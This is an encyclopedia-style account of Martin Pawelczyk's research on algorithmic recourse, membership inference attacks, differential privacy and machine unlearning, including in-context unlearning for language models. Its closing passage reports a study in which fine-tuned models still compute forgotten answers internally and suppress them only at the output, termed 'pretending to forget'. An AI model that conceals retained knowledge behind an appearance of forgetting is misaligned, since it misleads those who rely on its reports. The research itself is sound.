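# The research career of Martin Pawelczyk, from algorithmic recourse to machine unlearning

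## Education and early doctoral work on recourse, 2013–2021

Martin Pawelczyk is a computer scientist who works on the safety, privacy and interpretability of machine learning. He has held a tenure-track professorship in Responsible Computing at the University of Vienna since February 2026. According to his curriculum vitae on the university's website, he studied for a bachelor's degree in economics at the University of Cologne and the Université du Québec à Montréal from 2013 to 2016. He then took master's degrees in econometrics at the University of Edinburgh (2016–2017) and statistics at the London School of Economics (2017–2018). In 2018 he began a doctorate in computer science at the University of Tübingen under Gjergji Kasneci. Pawelczyk says on his own website that during his doctorate he also interned at JP Morgan AI Research, where he worked on explaining automated trading models.

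His doctoral papers stayed close to economics. They use mostly credit records, and their central quantity is how much a person rejected by an algorithm must change to get a different decision.

### Basic concepts

A bank might use a machine-learning model to score loan applications and, based on its output, refuse an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The bank could try to explain how the model works, but the model may consist of millions of interacting variables, and the bank may regard it as a trade secret. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling her instead that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of a person's data for which the model would give the desired decision, ideally the version that changes the data least.

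Wachter and colleagues thought such statements could help people understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to do differently next time. Pawelczyk's doctoral work is about the last of these uses, which researchers call algorithmic recourse, meaning changes a person can make to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. Recourse is usually found through a counterfactual explanation, but a counterfactual only provides recourse if the person can make the change it describes. "If you were ten years older, you would have got the loan" may be correct, but the applicant cannot act on it.

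Pawelczyk's later research concerns the data that the applicant leaves behind. Suppose the bank uses her record, along with those of thousands of other people, to train its next model. A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given example was in its training data. Models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones, so an unusually small error on her record suggests that the model was trained on it.

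Researchers now usually score these attacks by their true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate such as 1%. For example, an attacker might test 1,000 people whose records the bank used and 1,000 outsiders whose records it did not. The attacker makes the test strict enough that it wrongly flags only 10 of the outsiders, then counts how many of the real members it catches. If it catches 10, the true positive rate is 0.01, which is no better than chance; if it catches 200, the rate is 0.20. Earlier work often reported results at false positive rates between 3% and 40%, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) criticises as too high to mean much in practice. A test that wrongly flags 40 of every 100 outsiders tells the attacker little about anyone it flags. *LeakBoost* (2026) still uses the true positive rate at low false positive rates as one of its two primary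 measures.

Finally, the applicant may ask the bank to delete her data, as she is entitled to do under the right to be forgotten in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But deleting her row from a database does not change a model that has already trained on it. The sure remedy is retraining the model from scratch without the forget set, the examples that the bank has to remove (here, one row). For a large model, this takes far too much computation to do at every request. Machine unlearning is the attempt to get the same result with less computation, by changing a trained model, or its behaviour, so that it acts as if certain training examples had never been used. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024), in *In-Context Unlearning*, measure success against retraining. Since training involves chance, they compare two distributions of models, and unlearning works to the extent that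 no test can determine whether a given model came from the unlearning procedure or from retraining. They use membership inference as the test.

### The standard objective and its weak spot

Most recourse methods solve some version of one optimisation problem. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, write it like this:

x̌ = arg min over x′ ∈ A of [ ℓ(h(x′), 1) + λ · d(x, x′) ]

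Here x is the applicant's current data, x′ is a candidate replacement, and A is the set of candidates that keep fixed whatever she cannot change. The model is h, and 1 stands for approval. The first term, the prediction loss ℓ (a squared error), is small when the model's output for x′ is close to approval. The second term, d, measures how much she must change to get from x to x′, for example as the sum of the absolute changes. λ balances the two terms. A large λ keeps the search near the applicant's current data but may stop it short of an approval, while a small λ lets it reach approval but may require larger changes than necessary.

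Wachter and colleagues found that the recommended changes depend heavily on d. Using a model that predicted students' scores from grade average, law school entrance test and race, they searched for changes that would bring each student to the average score. With unscaled squared distance, and race restricted to its two codes, the recommendation for a student with a grade average of 2.7 was to raise it to 8.4. One point of grade average counted as much as one point on the test, although grades vary over a much narrower range. After the researchers rescaled the features and switched to absolute distances, the recommendation for the same student was to keep the same grades and raise the test result from 18.3 to 34.9.

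Rescaling fixes that case but not the general problem, which is that the formula does not require x′ to resemble a real person.

### C-CHVAE: searching among plausible people

Pawelczyk's first major paper, *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, takes up this problem. He wrote it with Kasneci and with Klaus Broelemann of the German credit bureau Schufa, and presented it at The Web Conference in 2020. Their method, C-CHVAE (Counterfactual Conditional Heterogeneous Autoencoder), searches among the rows of data that a generative model of the population can produce, rather than among all possible rows.

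The generative model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a person's row of data into a short list of numbers, called the latent representation, and the decoder expands such a list back into a row. After training, a small change to the latent representation should produce a row describing a slightly different person who could plausibly exist.

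1. Divide the columns into free ones, such as debt, and immutable ones, such as age. Train the autoencoder to model the free columns given the immutable ones.
2. Encode the refused applicant's data as a latent point ẑ.
3. Perturb it: draw random points from a thin shell around ẑ.
4. Decode each point into a new set of free features, and put the applicant's own immutable features back beside them.
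5. Query the classifier with each result. If some of them win approval, return the one whose latent point lies nearest to ẑ. If none does, widen the shell and repeat. If the search leaves the range of latent points that the training data occupy, report that no suggestion consistent with the data exists.

The method looks for the smallest perturbation δ such that f(g(ẑ + δ), xᵖ) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier, g the decoder and xᵖ the immutable features. It measures the size of the change in the latent space rather than in the original data. Nobody has to decide how to weigh a change in income against a change in the number of credit cards, because the autoencoder has learned from the data which people resemble each other. The immutable features stay fixed and also shape the neighbourhood in which the search takes place, so a young applicant's suggestions come from what is typical for people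 like her. The method models different types of columns with different distributions, for example a log-normal for monthly income and a Poisson for the number of late payments. It uses only the classifier's output, so it works with any kind of classifier.

Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrated what they wanted to avoid with an invented 22-year-old without a college degree who has been refused credit. One method would have her cut her credit card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raise her savings from $200 to $600. Another would have her raise her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and reduce her loans elsewhere from five to two. Either set of changes would get her approved. The paper introduces a measure of difficulty based on how many percentile points of the population she has to move through on each feature. The debt and savings changes take 20 points each, for a total of 40. The income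 change alone takes 55 points, and the loans add 20, for a total of 75.

The paper measures effort in percentile points and realism with two tests from earlier work by Thibault Laugel and colleagues. The proximity test checks whether the suggested profile is an outlier by comparing its distance to the nearest genuinely creditworthy person with that person's distance to the nearest other creditworthy person. The connectedness test checks whether a chain of short steps, all on the approved side, links the profile to a genuinely creditworthy person. In the made-up example, the advice about debt and savings passes both tests, and the advice to quadruple her income fails both.

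The first experiment used 10,000 artificial points in three clusters and a rule that approved any point above a certain height. Two existing methods moved rejected points straight up, the shortest way over the line, so points from the lower right cluster landed in the upper right corner, where the data-generating process produces no points. C-CHVAE mostly moved them to populated regions. The real data came from two standard credit datasets. "Give Me Some Credit" records whether borrowers got into financial distress within two years, and HELOC records whether applicants repaid a home equity line of credit. C-CHVAE did better than three rival methods on both tests of realism on both datasets, by as much as 20 percentage points on the outlier test for "Give Me Some Credit".

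On real data, C-CHVAE's realistic suggestions were harder to attain than those of its rivals. On "Give Me Some Credit" they required larger total and maximum shifts in percentiles, and on HELOC the maximum shift was again larger. The example of the 22-year-old is therefore slightly misleading, because the realistic advice in her case was also the easy advice. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020), a UAI conference paper, gives a case that helps explain the difference. For an applicant with seven late payments on record, a method that favours small changes proposed one fewer payment 30–59 days late and two more payments 60–89 days late, whereas C-CHVAE proposed a record with no late payments at all. The paper's main finding was that suggestions like C-CHVAE's require larger changes under one fixed model but more often stay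 valid under a different model of similar accuracy. Statisticians call the existence of many such near-equal models predictive multiplicity.

The method works with any classifier, but the comparison on real data used mainly linear ones because some of the competing methods could not handle others. The study involved no applicants, and it measured effort in percentile points, which are a rough proxy. They count how many people stand between the applicant and her goal, and 20 points of income may be much harder to gain than 20 points of savings.

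In *TABCF*, Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024) later compared their own transformer-based autoencoder method with four older methods, including C-CHVAE, on five financial datasets, with 1,000 test cases from each. C-CHVAE found a valid counterfactual 97% of the time, against 99% for TABCF and 54% for REVISE, another method that searches an autoencoder's latent space. It also made the smallest numerical changes of all five methods, with an average distance of 0.43 against 1.17 for TABCF. This does not contradict the less favorable 2020 result, which compared C-CHVAE with different methods and measured distance in percentiles rather than standard deviations. However, C-CHVAE changed every numerical feature in nearly every case, while TABCF changed 83% of them. An applicant may well find it harder to adjust her income, debts, credit lines and everything else by a little than to make one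 large change.

### CARLA: a common test bench

For their comparison, Panagiotou and colleagues used implementations of the older methods from CARLA, a software library that Pawelczyk had built at Tübingen with Sascha Bielawski, Johannes van den Heuvel, Tobias Richter and Kasneci.

By 2021 new recourse methods were appearing faster than anyone could compare them. Research groups wrote code for a single machine-learning framework and a few datasets, and many repositories held little more than installation notes and a script to reproduce the original paper's results. In *CARLA* (2021), Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues complained that people therefore chose methods largely by availability. The choice matters to the applicant because the advice she receives depends heavily on which method the bank uses. CARLA (Counterfactual And Recourse LibrAry) is an open-source Python package that gives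 the methods a common interface, so users can plug in their own classifier or add a new method and test it against the others. The paper appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

The first version of CARLA covered 11 methods. Six of them, including the original approach of Wachter and colleagues, treat the features as independent of each other. This makes advice look easier to follow than it is, because features such as income and years in a job tend to change together. The other five account for such correlations, either with an autoencoder or by following paths through a graph of real data points. C-CHVAE was not among the 11, but it must have been added later, since the 2024 comparison used CARLA's version of it. The team left out methods built on causal models, which usually require the true causal graph, and this is rarely known in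 practice.

The benchmark ran on three datasets: Adult (census records, with the task of predicting an income above $50,000), COMPAS (criminal records, predicting reoffending) and "Give Me Some Credit". For each, the team trained a small neural network and a logistic regression. They then applied six measures:

- cost, both as the number of features changed and as the size of the changes;
- violations of constraints, such as a change to age or sex;
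- support, the agreement between the model's decision for the suggested profile and its decisions for the five nearest real people;
- redundancy, the number of changes that one could undo without losing the approval;
- success rate;
- running time.

No method won overall. The table gives some of the results for the neural network on the Adult data.

| Method | Features treated as | Support (higher is better) | Redundant changes | Success rate | Seconds |
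|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | independent | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 1.59 |
| DiCE | independent | 0.71 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Growing Spheres | independent | 0.30 | 3.77 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Wachter | independent | 0.23 | 4.45 | 0.50 | 15.72 |
| CLUE | correlated | 0.82 | 8.05 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| FACE-EPS | correlated | 0.65 | 5.19 | 0.99 | 4.36 |
| REVISE | correlated | 0.20 | 8.65 | 1.00 | 8.33 |

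AR-LIME shows why a benchmark needs several measures. It approximates the classifier with a linear model around the applicant and solves for the smallest change. Its suggestions include no unnecessary changes, and it would have looked excellent in a paper that reported only the size of the changes. But it found a working suggestion for only 28% of the people in this test, and for only 7% on "Give Me Some Credit".

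The results also test the idea behind C-CHVAE, that modelling the population keeps advice realistic. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that methods which account for correlations have better support on average. On "Give Me Some Credit", with the neural network, they average 0.99, against 0.74 for the other methods. However, 93% of the people in that dataset belong to the favourable class, so almost any neighbourhood there is full of them. On Adult, where only 24% do, the averages are closer, at 0.48 and 0.42. REVISE, which searches an autoencoder's latent space much as C-CHVAE does, has the lowest support in the table there, so using an autoencoder evidently does not guarantee realistic advice.

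CLUE and REVISE, the two methods in the table that use a decoder, also have the highest redundancy. The paper attributes their tendency to change many features at once to the decoder, which reconstructs a person's data imprecisely, so that even features that should stay the same are slightly altered. C-CHVAE also has a decoder, which is probably why it changed every numerical feature in the 2024 tests.

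### The thesis

Pawelczyk's doctoral thesis, *On the Generation of Realistic and Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), has three aims: realistic recourse, which C-CHVAE addresses; a shared benchmark, which CARLA provides; and robust recourse. Robust recourse is advice that still works when a person follows it inexactly (the problem behind the method PROBE) or when other people's deletion requests force a change in the model. Pawelczyk took the oral examination on 19 June 2023, and the University of Tübingen published the thesis on 19 January 2024.

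## Robust recourse, data deletion and privacy, 2021–2023

From 2021, Pawelczyk held posts elsewhere while working on his doctorate in Tübingen. The University of Vienna lists him as a research fellow at Harvard from 2021 to 2023 and at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum from 2022 to 2023. He also did an internship at JP Morgan, for which he gives no date. His co-authors in these years include Himabindu Lakkaraju and Seth Neel at Harvard and Asia Biega at the Max Planck Institute. With Lakkaraju's group he worked on OpenXAI (NeurIPS 2022), a benchmark for explanations that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

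C-CHVAE and most of the methods in CARLA assume that the applicant follows the advice exactly and that the bank still uses the same model when she reapplies. Pawelczyk's next papers drop these assumptions. Asking why a bank might change its model led him to consider the people in the training data as well as the applicant.

### PROBE: advice that tolerates mistakes

Suppose the bank tells a refused applicant to raise her salary by $500. Her raise may come to $505, or to $499.95, and if the advice was only just enough for an approval, the missing five cents cost her the loan. The standard objective encourages such advice because it penalises every dollar of unnecessary change. In *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, Pawelczyk and colleagues measure the problem with the recourse invalidation rate, the probability that a recommended change fails when the person carries it out inexactly:

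Δ(x̌) = E[ h(x̌) − h(x̌ + ε) ]

x̌ is the recommended profile, h is the model's decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), and ε is the random error in what the applicant does. They assume this error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ on every feature. Since h(x̌) is 1, each possible error counts as 0 if the applicant still gets the loan and 1 if she does not, and Δ is the average of these values.

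For logistic regression the rate has an exact formula. The model computes a score f and approves anyone whose score is above zero. Let s be the score at the recommended profile. Because f is linear, the applicant's errors add a normally distributed amount to s, with standard deviation σ‖∇f‖, where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient and measures how steeply the score changes. She fails if the errors pull her score below zero, which happens with probability

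Δ = 1 − Φ( s / (σ‖∇f‖) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A recourse exactly on the decision boundary has s = 0, and since Φ(0) = 0.5, it fails half the time. To bring the failure rate down to r, the bank should aim for a score of s = σ‖∇f‖ · Φ⁻¹(1 − r). With σ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 2, a 5% failure rate needs s = 0.1 × 2 × 1.645 ≈ 0.33. In terms of probability, the bank should aim for a profile to which the model gives a 58% chance of the good outcome, instead of 50%.

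The safety margin requires extra effort from the applicant. In this example she has to go 0.16 units past the boundary for a 5% failure rate and 0.23 units for 1%, so the last few percentage points take disproportionate effort. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that people will differ in how much extra effort they want to make for safety, and their method PROBE (Probabilistically ROBust rEcourse) lets each applicant choose r. It adds a penalty, max(0, Δ − r), to the usual terms for prediction and distance, then adjusts the profile by gradient descent until the model approves it and the estimated failure rate is below r. For neural networks, it treats the score as linear near the candidate profile.

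They compared PROBE with ordinary methods and with two earlier robust methods designed for the worst case. ROAR, which Lakkaraju co-wrote, guards against small changes in the model, and ARAR guards against small changes in the person's data. The table shows results on the Adult census data with σ = 0.1 and a PROBE target of 35%.

| Model | Method | Share of people with working advice | Invalidation rate | Average cost |
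|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Wachter | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | ARAR | 1.00 | 0.02 | 2.68 |
| Logistic regression | ROAR | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.56 |
| Logistic regression | PROBE | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.56 |
| Neural network | Wachter | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Neural network | ARAR | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Neural network | ROAR | 0.94 | 0.00 | 19.80 |
| Neural network | PROBE | 0.99 | 0.35 | 1.43 |

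PROBE recommended smaller changes than ROAR and ARAR, but its advice was mostly not more robust, although the paper's introduction describes it as both more robust and requiring three times less change. With logistic regression, ROAR's advice practically never failed on any of the three datasets, while PROBE's failed between 24% and 34% of the time. PROBE had the lower failure rate only against ARAR on "Give Me Some Credit" and in neural-network tests where the competing method found working advice for at most 6% of people. Its main advantages are that it nearly always finds a recommendation and lets applicants choose how much extra change to accept in return for a lower risk of failure.

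The simulated errors were also very large. Pawelczyk and colleagues scaled every feature from 0 to 1, so at σ = 0.1 a typical error is a tenth of the feature's range. An error of five cents on a $500 raise is far smaller, and real applicants would probably fail less often than the table shows.

### When other people delete their data

An applicant who follows recourse advice exactly can still be refused if the bank has since replaced its model, which it may have had to do because someone else exercised their right to be forgotten. In *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022), Pawelczyk and Biega, with Tobias Leemann and Gjergji Kasneci of Tübingen, studied how much a few such requests could damage everyone else's recourse. The paper appeared at ICLR 2023, as did PROBE.

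They use two measures. Recourse outcome instability applies when the applicant keeps following the old advice. It is the absolute difference between the old and new models' outputs for the profile she was aiming for, |f_old(x̌) − f_new(x̌)|. If the outputs are yes-or-no decisions, it equals 1 when the advice no longer works. Recourse action instability applies when the bank issues new advice, and it is the distance between the old recommended profile and the new one. For example, an applicant who has spent a year paying off a credit card may find that the new advice recommends a different change.

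How far the model moves depends on whose data disappears. In linear regression, deleting person i changes the model's weights by

dᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ)

X is the table of training data and xᵢ is the person's row in it. The residual rᵢ is the gap between the person's actual outcome and the model's prediction, and the leverage hᵢᵢ measures how unusual the person's features are. The outcome instability is at most the length of dᵢ times the length of x̌. Deleting a typical borrower whom the model predicts well therefore barely changes the model, but deleting someone with very unusual features and a surprising outcome, such as a top earner who defaulted, can shift it for everybody.

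Ordinary neural networks have no such formula, so Pawelczyk and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel from learning theory. An infinitely wide network, suitably initialised and trained by gradient descent, behaves like a regression with this kernel, and that regression has an exact solution.

Finding the most damaging set of deletions is NP-hard, so they searched greedily:

1. Delete each training example on its own and measure the damage to the recourses.
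2. Remove the example whose deletion does the most damage, and refit the model.
3. Repeat with the remaining examples until the allowed number of deletions is used up (at most 14 in the experiments).

A greedy search can miss the most harmful combination, so the true worst case may be worse than the one it finds. The main experiments used the HELOC credit data and a survey of 21,790 American law students, where the task was to predict first-year grades. Everyone below the median score needed recourse, and the methods used the median as the target score.

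The paper gives inconsistent figures for its main result, the number of training examples whose removal can invalidate up to 95% of all recourses. The number is two in the abstract and one in the list of contributions, but in the main text's experiments, reaching 95% took about five deletions with linear models and roughly nine with kernel models. The larger numbers are safer to quote and are still remarkably small for training sets with thousands of people.

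PROBE's formula suggests why so few deletions can invalidate so much advice. Advice that aims exactly at the threshold has no margin, so a slight shift of the model in the wrong direction can invalidate most of it. The result therefore probably reflects the lack of a margin as much as the power of deletion requests. It is also a worst case, since random deletions did far less harm and there is no particular reason to expect the five most influential people all to request deletion, though a bank could hardly refuse them if they did. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried leaving the most influential examples out of training from the start, but this lowered the invalidation rate by at most six percentage points.

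They concluded that the two rights might fundamentally conflict for many combinations of model and recourse method. A few months later, Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023) gave a more hopeful answer in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation...*. Their method, ROCERF, searches for the nearest profile that would be approved by every model that could result from deleting any k of the n training examples. There are far too many of these models to retrain, so ROCERF checks a single condition instead of one per model. It estimates how much each single deletion would change the applicant's score, adds up the k most harmful changes, and requires the score to stay positive after subtracting them.

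For regularised logistic regression, Krishna and colleagues proved that a suitable safety margin keeps the advice valid after any k deletions, provided that a profile meeting the margin exists. The extra distance for the applicant is at most proportional to k/n, so when a bank has plenty of data and few deletion requests, reliable advice should require little more change than fragile advice. In their experiments with logistic regression, ROCERF's advice stayed valid almost 100% of the time, at an average recourse cost of 1.14 on the Adult data, against 1.04 for the method of Wachter and colleagues. Results with neural networks were mixed. On Adult, the cost rose to 4.06, against 1.00 for Wachter's method, and ROCERF did about as well as ROAR.

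However, Krishna and colleagues deleted between 0.5% and 5% of the training data at random. They did not test their own method against the greedy search, so only the theorem covers the worst case, and its assumptions are too strong for most neural networks. For simple models, the two rights look compatible if the bank builds a margin into its advice.

### What the advice reveals about the training data

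A person who never asks for deletion may still not want others to know that her record is in the bank's training data. If a model is trained on a hospital's records, being in the data means having been a patient there. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, AISTATS 2023) showed that recourse can reveal whether someone's record is in the training data. It introduced the first membership inference attacks to use recourse.

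Most such attacks test whether the model's error on the target's record is unusually small, which requires the model's output and the true outcome. Their attacker has only the record of a refused person and the one counterfactual that the system returned for it, and uses the distance between the two. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training examples, so people in the training data should lie further from the boundary than comparable people who are not. A method that returns the nearest approved profile in effect measures this distance. The simple version of the attack flags a person as part of the training data if their counterfactual is further away than some threshold.

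But some people are far from approval whether or not the model was trained on their data. The stronger version accounts for this with a likelihood-ratio test, a type of test Pawelczyk later used to check unlearning, under the name LiRA-Forget. The attacker draws fresh samples from the same population, trains a set of "shadow" models on them, and uses each to generate a recourse for the target. This gives the distances to expect if the target was not in the training data. The attacker fits a log-normal distribution to them and flags the target as part of the training data if the real distance is improbably large. The attack requires a good deal of knowledge: the target's full record, data from the same population, and details of how the owner trained the model and generates recourse.

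The experiments used the Adult and HELOC datasets and a set of hospital records on diabetes patients, where the task was to predict readmission within 30 days. The model's owner and the attacker each received 5,000 records. The model was a neural network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 nodes. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) report in the preprint that they trained it for 250 epochs, or passes through the data. A model trained this way can easily overfit. The table gives the stronger attack's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, where random guessing would score 0.01.

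| Dataset | Features | Wachter | Growing Spheres | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14 | 0.0158 | 0.0095 | 0.0134 |
| HELOC | 23 | 0.0135 | 0.0372 | 0.0513 |
| Diabetes | 42 | 0.0113 | 0.0159 | no recourse found |

The abstract's phrase "significant privacy leakage" fits the results on HELOC but not those on the other two datasets, where the attack was close to guessing. In the worst case, C-CHVAE on HELOC, the attack correctly flagged about 5% of members and wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. If the attacker tested equal numbers of each, about five in six of the people flagged would be members.

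With C-CHVAE, Pawelczyk's own method, people in the training data were closer to their counterfactuals than people outside it, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The attack worked only after the researchers reversed its rule. They suggest that the autoencoder, which makes the advice realistic, also causes this privacy leak, because generative models tend to produce outputs that resemble their training examples.

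To find out what drives leakage, they generated artificial data and applied Wachter's method to it. With logistic regression and 5,000 training examples, the distances of members and outsiders grew further apart as the number of features rose from 100 to 7,000. The stronger attack beat even attacks that use the model's error and the true outcome, although simple thresholds began to do better at around 5,000 features, where there are as many features as examples. With neural networks, a larger model made no difference when the data had 50 features but drastically raised leakage when they had 150. A large model with many features can fit its training examples individually, and the attack detects this overfitting. The number of features cannot fully explain the leakage, since the diabetes data have more features than HELOC but leaked less.

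### Differential privacy and a later attack

The usual protection against membership inference is differential privacy, which adds randomness so that including or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. The smaller ε is, the stronger the protection. Pawelczyk and colleagues state that if the recourse method satisfies this condition, no attack can achieve a balanced accuracy above

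1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε))/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the members and the non-members that the attack classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The limit is 0.70 for ε = 0.5 and 0.82 for ε = 1, which is not very reassuring on its own.

Biega and her co-authors on the deletion paper had conjectured that differential privacy would make recourse more stable, because deleting one person's data changes a model little if the model depends little on any one person. But the privacy paper warns that private training makes models less accurate and may move the decision boundary further from applicants, who would then have to make larger changes to get a favorable decision.

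In the workshop paper *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023), Huang, Swoopes and colleagues at Harvard, including Lakkaraju, tested two defences. Both reduced the balanced accuracy of the attacks to about 0.5 in nearly all tests, well below the theoretical limit. One defence, which trains the logistic regression itself with differential privacy, severely reduced the model's accuracy. On HELOC, test accuracy fell from 85% to 56% at ε = 1, which left the model of little use for recommending recourse.

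The other defence leaves the model unchanged and adds random noise to the applicant's predicted probability before computing her recourse. Huang and colleagues consider this the more promising of the two. But at ε = 1 the noise has an average size of 1, as large as the range of possible probabilities, so the advice can bear little relation to how far she is from approval. Their privacy proof also seems to have a gap, because its last step uses the model's weights, which come from the private data without added noise, and the theorem they rely on does not allow this. Pawelczyk continued to work on provable protection with Leemann and Kasneci in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (NeurIPS 2023), which frames the guarantee in terms of membership inference.

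An attacker may not need to query the system. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks Against Synthetic Data*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who has only counterfactuals that the system gave to other people and a few hundred records from the same population. They treat the counterfactuals as a synthetic dataset and combine six existing attacks on such data, some of which check whether the target's record is unusually close to the released ones.

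The new attack was tested on four datasets with four recourse methods each. In 15 of the 16 combinations, it was better than the 2023 distance attack at ranking training-set members above non-members, but it was still usually weak. Its highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate was 0.047, on HELOC, with a method that returns real training records as counterfactuals. The distance attack was mostly no better than guessing. With Wachter's method on HELOC, it reached only 0.004, compared with 0.0135 in the 2023 paper.

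This comparison may be unfair to the distance attack. Babaei and colleagues did not test C-CHVAE, the method on which the attack had worked best. They also say the attack classifies people with unusually large distances as outsiders, when it should classify them as members. The mistake comes from the 2023 paper, whose pseudocode swaps the two labels and contradicts its own equation. If the new study's code also swaps them, that could help explain why the attack ranked outsiders above members slightly more than half the time in 12 of the 16 combinations. Reversing the ranking would still leave the attack close to chance in those 12.

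## Machine unlearning research at Harvard, 2023–2025

After his doctorate, Pawelczyk was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard from 2023 to 2025, according to the University of Vienna. His advisers were Lakkaraju and Neel, his co-authors on the paper about the privacy risks of recourse.

Pawelczyk's earlier work on deletion requests used models simple enough to refit for each deletion, but at Harvard he studied models too large for that. He first proposed an unlearning method that needs no access to the model's internals, then helped show that eight existing methods are less effective than retraining.

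### In-context unlearning

Most unlearning methods change the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A company that only rents access to a language model cannot change them, and even the model's owner needs expensive hardware to do so. *In-Context Unlearning* (ICML 2024), by Pawelczyk and colleagues, changes the prompt instead. The method builds on in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt.

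Suppose a bank has fine-tuned a language model on its customers' records, meaning that it took an existing model and trained it further. Each record carries a credit rating of positive, neutral or negative. Alice, whose rating is positive, asks the bank to delete her data. From then on, the bank builds every prompt from three parts:

1. Alice's record with a different rating, chosen at random. If several people have asked for deletion, all their records go here, each with a changed rating.
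2. Two to six other records with their correct ratings.
3. The record of the new applicant, which the model has to rate.

Training on Alice's record makes the model more confident about her rating. The false rating in the prompt lowers that confidence, and the correct examples keep it from falling too far. With only two correct examples, it fell too far, and in a test with one deletion the forgotten example became easier to detect than with no unlearning (an overall detection score of 0.67 against 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5). Four or six correct examples worked better.

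The researchers also tested two variants, one that left the forgotten example's label unchanged and one that mislabelled a different training example instead. Both hid the forgotten example less well, so the effect depends on changing that example's label.

### LiRA-Forget and the results

To measure how closely the model's output resembles that of a retrained model, Pawelczyk and colleagues use LiRA-Forget, a likelihood-ratio test like the one in the recourse privacy paper:

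1. Fine-tune ten models on random subsets of the data, so that five have trained on a given forget set and five have not.
2. Apply the unlearning method to the five that have.
3. Record how confident each model is in the correct label of each forgotten example. Fit one normal distribution to the confidences of the unlearned models and another to those of the models that never saw the example.
4. For a model of unknown origin, compute how much better the first distribution explains its confidences cᵢ than the second:

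Λ = ∏ᵢ p_unlearned(cᵢ) / p_retrained(cᵢ)

A large Λ suggests that the model was once trained on the forget set. If unlearning worked perfectly, Λ would always be 1. Each distribution is estimated roughly, from five models, so a method that passes this test might still fail one that uses more models.

The experiments used the open language models Bloom, in sizes from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and Llama-2, with 7 billion. The researchers fine-tuned them on 25,000 examples from each of several datasets, including film reviews (SST-2), Amazon reviews, news articles (AG News) and questions about short passages (SQuAD). They then removed 1, 5, 10 or 20 examples. They compared their method with gradient ascent, the only other unlearning method for language models they could find, which changes the parameters to increase the model's error on the forget set.

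With the 1.1-billion-parameter Bloom model, in-context unlearning left forgotten examples harder to detect than gradient ascent did in 14 of 16 cases. But gradient ascent was a weak baseline, since it did worse than no unlearning at all at 5 and 10 deletions. In-context unlearning also needed about half the memory on Llama-2 (30–34 GB against 65–69 GB). Gradient ascent preserved accuracy better when there were few deletions, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 20 deletions.

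The SQuAD results show that the method can reduce a model's accuracy. In this test, the first part of the prompt pairs each forgotten question with a random answer from the dataset. With ten deletions, the true positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 0.0247 to 0.0140. Since chance is 0.01, this removed about 73% of the detectable trace, but the model's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%. With five deletions, accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 68.7%, but 59% of the trace remained. Losing twelve points of accuracy on everyone's questions is a large sacrifice to hide a trace that was already faint. Even before unlearning, the test identified fewer than 3% of the training examples.

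Longer prompts also take longer to process. On Llama-2, a query took 0.42 seconds with one deletion and 1.64 seconds with 20. According to the paper, the design cannot handle much larger numbers of deletions, and its use for open-ended writing is unclear.

### Does a changed label count as forgetting?

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, objected that in-context unlearning makes a model give wrong answers, which "does not constitute true forgetting". They wanted the model to say "forgot" when a question involves something the prompt tells it to forget. For example, if the prompt marks "Paris" for forgetting, the model should answer "forgot" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. Their fine-tuned version of Llama-2 (7B) answered "forgot" to 85% of the questions it was supposed to forget and answered 80% of the others correctly.

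In the same comparison, in-context unlearning scored 0% on forgetting because the score counts only the literal answer "forgot", which Pawelczyk's method never tries to produce. Takashiro and colleagues want to withhold a fact from certain users, while Pawelczyk and colleagues want to remove the effect of one training example. A model retrained without a particular positive film review would usually still recognise it as positive, because it has read thousands of others, so "forgot" would be a wrong answer for Pawelczyk's purpose.

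The objection has more force where the method does make the model worse, as on SQuAD. But Takashiro and colleagues' own models do not forget in a deeper sense. The team found that the models still worked out the correct answer in their middle layers and suppressed it only in the last one, which the team calls pretending to forget.

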